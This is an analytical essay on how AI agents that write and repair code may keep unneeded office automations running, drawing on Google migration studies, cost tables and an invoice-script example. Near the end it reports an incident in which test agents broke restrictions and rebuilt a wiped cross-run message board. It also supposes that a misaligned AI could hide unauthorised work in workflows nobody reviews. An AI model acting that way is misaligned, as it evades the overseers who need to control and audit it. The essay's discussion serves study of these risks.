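Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools for AI agents that developers created in public projects between November 2024 and February 2026. Neither figure shows how much of this software people would have written without AI, or how much is still in use.

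The cost of building used to prevent some bad automations, because the builder usually paid it. A script that would save its builder $400 a year for two years isn't worth writing if it takes $1,200 worth of time. If AI cuts the writing to $100, the builder comes out $700 ahead, but if other people then spend $1,000 a year on upkeep, the company as a whole loses $1,300. If AI also cuts the upkeep to $300 a year, the company gains $100. So building more isn't necessarily a problem. If AI cut the upkeep of every automation by 70%, a company could have three times as many and still spend less on upkeep than before.

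### Repair removes a natural ending

Some unowned automations end because they break and nobody can fix them. It is unclear how many, but AI repair could make these automations last much longer. If an unowned script has a 30% chance each year of breaking for good, it lasts a little over three years on average. If AI can repair nine out of ten of those breakdowns, the yearly chance falls to 3% and the average rises to about 33 years, unless something else ends the script first.

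If a script breaks and nobody complains for three months, people probably didn't need it. Google and Meta test for this deliberately by switching things off on a trial basis before deleting them. If an agent repairs the script overnight, the company doesn't find out whether anyone would have missed it.

Google already uses AI for repairs of this kind, under supervision. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* describes a tool that returns a model's failed change to it with the error message so that it can try a fix, which often works. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one project more fully, in which the system ran every night until it had no more code to update. An instruction such as "keep the invoices matched" has no comparable end point.

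Engineers on that project usually had to undo some of the model's changes because they were wrong or unnecessary. Today's models are much more capable, but an agent working without a reviewer could still leave unnecessary changes in place for years. It might also add more than it removes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that contributions made with agents add tests more often than human ones do, and change or delete existing tests less often. Obsolete tests may build up where agents do most of the work, but confirming this would require a study that follows projects over time. Someone retiring an AI-maintained workflow may then have to remove more code than its builder left behind.

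People also learn how a system works by repairing it. Someone who fixes the invoice script once a year has to relearn how it works each time, but if an agent fixes it, nobody at the company relearns it. Shen and Tamkin's trial and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study of accountants both point to this kind of loss. It can happen even if AI-assisted code is no harder to extend, as in Borg and colleagues' experiment, because the company's staff may not have read even code that is easy to understand.

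On the other hand, an AI agent needs written instructions, so a company that relies on one may write down more than it used to. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe "playbooks", text files of instructions that Google's agents follow when writing code for a particular team. An AI model drafted one from two finished examples, with an engineer supervising, and the team improved it after each run. A playbook would be much better than the invoice script's single comment, but it wouldn't explain the analyst's exception for one customer unless somebody had told the agent about it.

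### Old code that AI helps to replace

The best evidence that AI could remove old systems comes from Google's code migrations, in which engineers replace an outdated component throughout the company's software. Several of these migrations had been stalled for years.

| Migration | Amount of work | Saving compared with doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Longer identification numbers for things such as users and advertising campaigns | 39 kinds of number, 595 code changes | About 50% of the time |
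| A newer version of JUnit, a testing library | 5,359 files in three months | No figure given |
| A newer library for dates and times | Many small and medium groups of files, with larger ones still to do | About 89% of the time for small groups |
| AI models moved from the TensorFlow framework to JAX | YouTube models with thousands of lines of code | 6.4 to 8 times faster |

The first project migrated numbers that were going to run out. Migrating one such number by hand had previously taken about two years. With AI, three developers migrated 39 in twelve months, and the model wrote at least a first draft of 74% of the code changes. The developers themselves estimated the saving at 50%. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) report in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* that moving a complex model to JAX used to take an engineer several months and now takes a few weeks of AI-assisted work, followed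 by expert review.

Human review was still the slowest part. The identification-number changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. During the JUnit migration, Google limited how many changes its AI produced each week to avoid overwhelming the engineers who had to approve them.

However, a migration replaces a component underneath a program and leaves the program running. When AI moves an old test to the new version of JUnit, nobody has to ask whether the company still needs the test. Somebody might have asked if the old library had stopped working first. These results support the view that AI will clear out obsolete components, but they also suggest that it will keep the programs built on them running longer.

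Google also had central teams to do this work, so the results can't be credited to AI alone. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 38,156 code changes that Google made so that its software could run on Arm processors as well as the older x86 kind. Google has adapted about 30,000 software packages so far. It judged that even talking to every team would cost too much, so it automated most of the work and involved teams as little as possible. Conventional tools for changing code in bulk, rather than AI models, made 95% of the changes to build and release settings, which were by far the most common kind. They also made 58% of the changes that undid or cleaned up earlier work, but those accounted for only 5% of the lines involved.

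During the project, Google also deleted a 57,000-line tool for adapting software once nobody used it. The people who deleted it presumably knew what it was for and when it was no longer needed, but the analyst's colleagues didn't know either of those things about the invoice script.

### Whether AI makes removal safer

Removing something safely requires knowing what depends on it. AI helps less with this than it might seem to. In the TensorFlow migration, Google traced code dependencies with Kythe, a conventional indexing tool, because it was fast, cheap and reliable. AI agents then planned the work, starting with code that didn't depend on anything not yet migrated.

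This works because Google keeps its code in one indexed collection. Such an index wouldn't include credit control's spreadsheet or show that staff open the script's email every Monday. An AI agent that could search the company's email and shared files might find both, but few companies would want to give an agent that much access just to retire a script. The chance of a loss may therefore fall least for the small office automations that are most likely to have no owner.

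*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) compared how often code changes by AI agents and by people could break software that relied on the old behaviour. Overall, 3.45% of the agents' changes carried this risk, compared with 7.40% of people's. For maintenance work, however, the agents' changes carried it more often than people's did.

| Type of change | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
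| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Reorganising existing code | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Retiring an automation is more like maintenance than adding a feature, so these figures give reason to doubt that p will fall automatically. But the agents and the people may have taken on different maintenance tasks, and changes that could break something often don't break anything.

DoorDash's flag-removal system looks safer, since Chandratre and Datar found no bugs in its 50 removals. But that is a small sample. Even if each removal had a 5% chance of causing a bug, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none. DoorDash's agents could also look up which setting customers received, while a finance department has no equivalent record of who still needs a script.

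### The worked example with AI

The table adapts the earlier example of a script that costs $10,000 a year to maintain, brings in $2,000, and keeps running because one of 20 departments would have to pay to remove it. The figures for the effects of AI are invented.

| Situation | Total saving | One department's share | Cost of removal | Department's result | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
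| Without AI | $40,000 | $2,000 | $17,000 | −$15,000 | +$23,000 |
| AI cuts the work of removal to $1,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | −$4,000 | +$34,000 |
| AI also cuts the chance of a loss to 0.5% | $40,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 | +$500 | +$38,500 |
| AI also cuts upkeep to $3,000 a year | $5,000 | $250 | $1,500 | −$1,250 | +$3,500 |

Making the work cheaper isn't enough, because a 5% chance of losing $100,000 still costs $5,000 on average, more than one department would gain. Once removal is also safer, a department has a reason to act without a central team's help.

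Cheaper upkeep then removes that reason. The script now wastes only $1,000 a year, so each department's share of the five-year saving is $250, and no department will spend $1,500 to get it. The company would still gain $3,500 by retiring the script, so the incentive problem remains but is much smaller. A company would need about 3,300 such scripts to lose as much as it used to lose on 500, which could happen if AI makes scripts cheap enough to write.

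The company's loss also grows if AI keeps the script running longer. Over 20 years instead of five, retirement would save $20,000, and the company would be $18,500 better off. Each department's share of the savings would be $1,000, which is still less than the $1,500 cost of retiring the script.

These results depend on AI cutting upkeep by a lot, but not below $2,300 a year, because the company itself would then no longer gain from retiring the script. Even with upkeep at $3,000, retiring the script again costs the company more than it saves if people's understanding fades and the chance of a loss rises back above 4%.

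AI also makes a central removal team cheaper. One employee with a good AI agent might be able to investigate hundreds of scripts a year, work that used to need a whole team. But the company would still have to give that employee the authority to switch off other departments' automations, and accept that some decisions will be wrong.

### Usage bills and withdrawn models

AI agents might get more scrutiny than an old script on a server because they usually cost money each time they run and the models they use don't stay available for long.

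A bill gives somebody a reason to ask what an agent is for. Customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can export their usage by model and by API key, a password that identifies a program to the service. A manager can see what each workflow costs if each has its own key, but only the total for workflows that share one. Bills also give the builder more reason to care about the cost of upkeep, but only if the company charges them to the builder's department instead of a central technology budget.

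Bills don't help find dormant agents like those in the Arrakis figures, because an agent that never runs adds nothing to the bill. They are also weak evidence of whether active agents are useful, since a large bill may pay for something valuable. A redundant weekly job that costs ten cents a run adds only $5.20 to the year's bill, which is too little to prompt a review.

The withdrawal of old models is harder to ignore. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lasted until June 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but previews may get as little as two weeks. Its current schedule gives only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though. GPT-5, from August 2025,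 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

These model withdrawals stop automations. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from a platform for building automated workflows, warned users that any workflow using two of Anthropic's models would fail after that date until they chose a replacement. An agent tied to one model can therefore stop working when that model is withdrawn, even if its builder never set an end date.

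A model's retirement is a weak expiry date for a workflow, however. The warning may go to someone who has left. Anthropic emails customers who are actively using a model, but it tells those who reach it through a cloud provider to check the dates themselves instead of relying on an email. If somebody notices, the quickest fix is to replace one model's name with another's, which takes a minute and doesn't require anyone to ask whether the workflow is still useful.

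AI can also move a workflow to a new model when the old one is shut down. OpenAI tells customers that they can ask Codex, its coding agent, to move a project to the recommended replacement. It also publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form, so a maintenance agent could switch models before the old one closed. OpenAI advises customers to compare the two models' answers, speed and cost on typical requests, but that comparison would not test whether anyone needs the work. Some customers may also be able to pay for dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date.

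Withdrawing a model stops only the workflows that need it to run. If AI wrote and repaired the invoice script but the script is ordinary code, it will keep running, though the model will no longer be available to repair it. If an agent does the matching, the matching will stop, but the agent's passwords for the bank and the accounting system may still work. A company could make better use of withdrawal deadlines by refusing to move any workflow to a new model until a named person has stated what the workflow is for.

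### Who expects AI to entrench old systems

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on: "The agent stores the instruction, not the purpose". It argues that people gradually give control away to AI by delegating tasks in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. It proposes that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, no more access than the purpose requires, and an expiry date.

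Ordinary scripts don't store their purpose either, so this problem is older than AI. But a script that can't adapt tends to fail when its surroundings change, which gives people a chance to reconsider it. An agent can find a new way to carry out an instruction that no longer makes sense. A written purpose would help, because a reviewer who read "match payments until we have a package that does it" would know to retire the workflow once the package arrived. Rosenbacke and colleagues haven't tested their proposal, and an owner could copy the same vague sentence into every entry.

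*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that gradual AI development and ordinary incentives could lead people to lose influence over the systems that govern their lives, to the point of an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an openly hostile AI. An unowned invoice script is a long way from that, and evidence about one can't establish the other. In both arguments, though, each decision to hand over a task or skip a review can make sense to the person making it, while nobody is responsible for the combined result.

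*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms that the gradual scenarios rely on, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It observes that these scenarios share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption as people gradually lose power. The narrower claim about office workflows doesn't need that assumption, because an agent that can repair a script today could keep it running for years even if AI never improved again.

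Many engineers who work on old code expect the opposite. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* argues that language models could "radically change the way code is maintained in large enterprises" by making possible projects that used to cost too much. Rogers and Ranganathan add that without AI, organisations will find it harder and harder to adopt new technology and keep their systems secure. Google's results support this view, at least for code that somebody has decided to replace. But the argument is about how much work it takes to change a system, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about whether anyone will decide to change it. Both could be right if AI clears old systems quickly at companies that look for them and preserves them everywhere else.

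A workflow can persist in this way even if the AI maintaining it has no desire to keep itself or the workflow running. An agent told to fix errors will preserve a useless script for the same reason it preserves a useful one. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could still take advantage of the neglect, for example by using access that nobody reviews or hiding unauthorised work in a process whose logs nobody reads.

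An AI-maintained workflow may also persist because the original instruction is still active. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate. OpenAI wiped the message board they had been using, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. These agents had broken out of their restrictions, so they aren't typical of office software, and the incident doesn't show why they rebuilt the board. But if a company deletes an AI-built script and leaves the agent's instructions in place, the agent could similarly rebuild it, so the company would have to withdraw the instructions too.

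### When persistence is harmful and when it is merely cheap

Companies don't need to understand everything they run. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Manage Tech Debt in the AI Era*, which draws on research by the consulting firm Accenture, advises against trying to eliminate technical debt. For systems with little debt and little effect on the business, it recommends recording and monitoring the debt and giving repairs a low priority. Its example is a small personnel team whose obsolete reporting software may become unnecessary if the company merges the team with another unit. An AI-maintained job that cleans up temporary files could reasonably go in the same category, even if nobody has read its code for years.

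AI maintenance can make a workflow look worth keeping when it isn't, because the bill covers repairs but not the risk that a repair goes wrong. Suppose an AI agent maintains the invoice script for $300 a year, and the script still brings in $2,000 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 3% chance that a faulty repair marks $100,000 of unpaid invoices as paid, and the company never collects the money. That risk adds an expected $3,000 a year, so the expected upkeep is $3,300, which is more than the script brings in. With the cheaper and safer removal in the worked example, the company would gain $5,000 over five years by retiring the script.

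Running a workflow that nobody understands is dangerous mainly when nobody would notice a mistake in time to reverse it. A reader may spot an absurd number in a report and ignore the report, but an agent that pays suppliers or changes customers' records may do damage before anyone looks. Surapani and colleagues note that a growing share of the tools built for agents take actions. They argue that a person should be able to trace every important action to whoever authorised it, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and challenge it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. In an unowned workflow, even a perfect trace may lead to someone who has since left the organisation.

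AI could make automation easier to own. A manager who can't read code could ask a model to explain the invoice script, propose a change and test it. That might be enough for a simple script, and it would be much better than having no owner. But the manager would still need to know what a correct match looks like to tell whether the model had fixed the script or only stopped it from reporting errors. A company could easily check this by asking the manager to match ten payments by hand once a year and compare the results with the script's.
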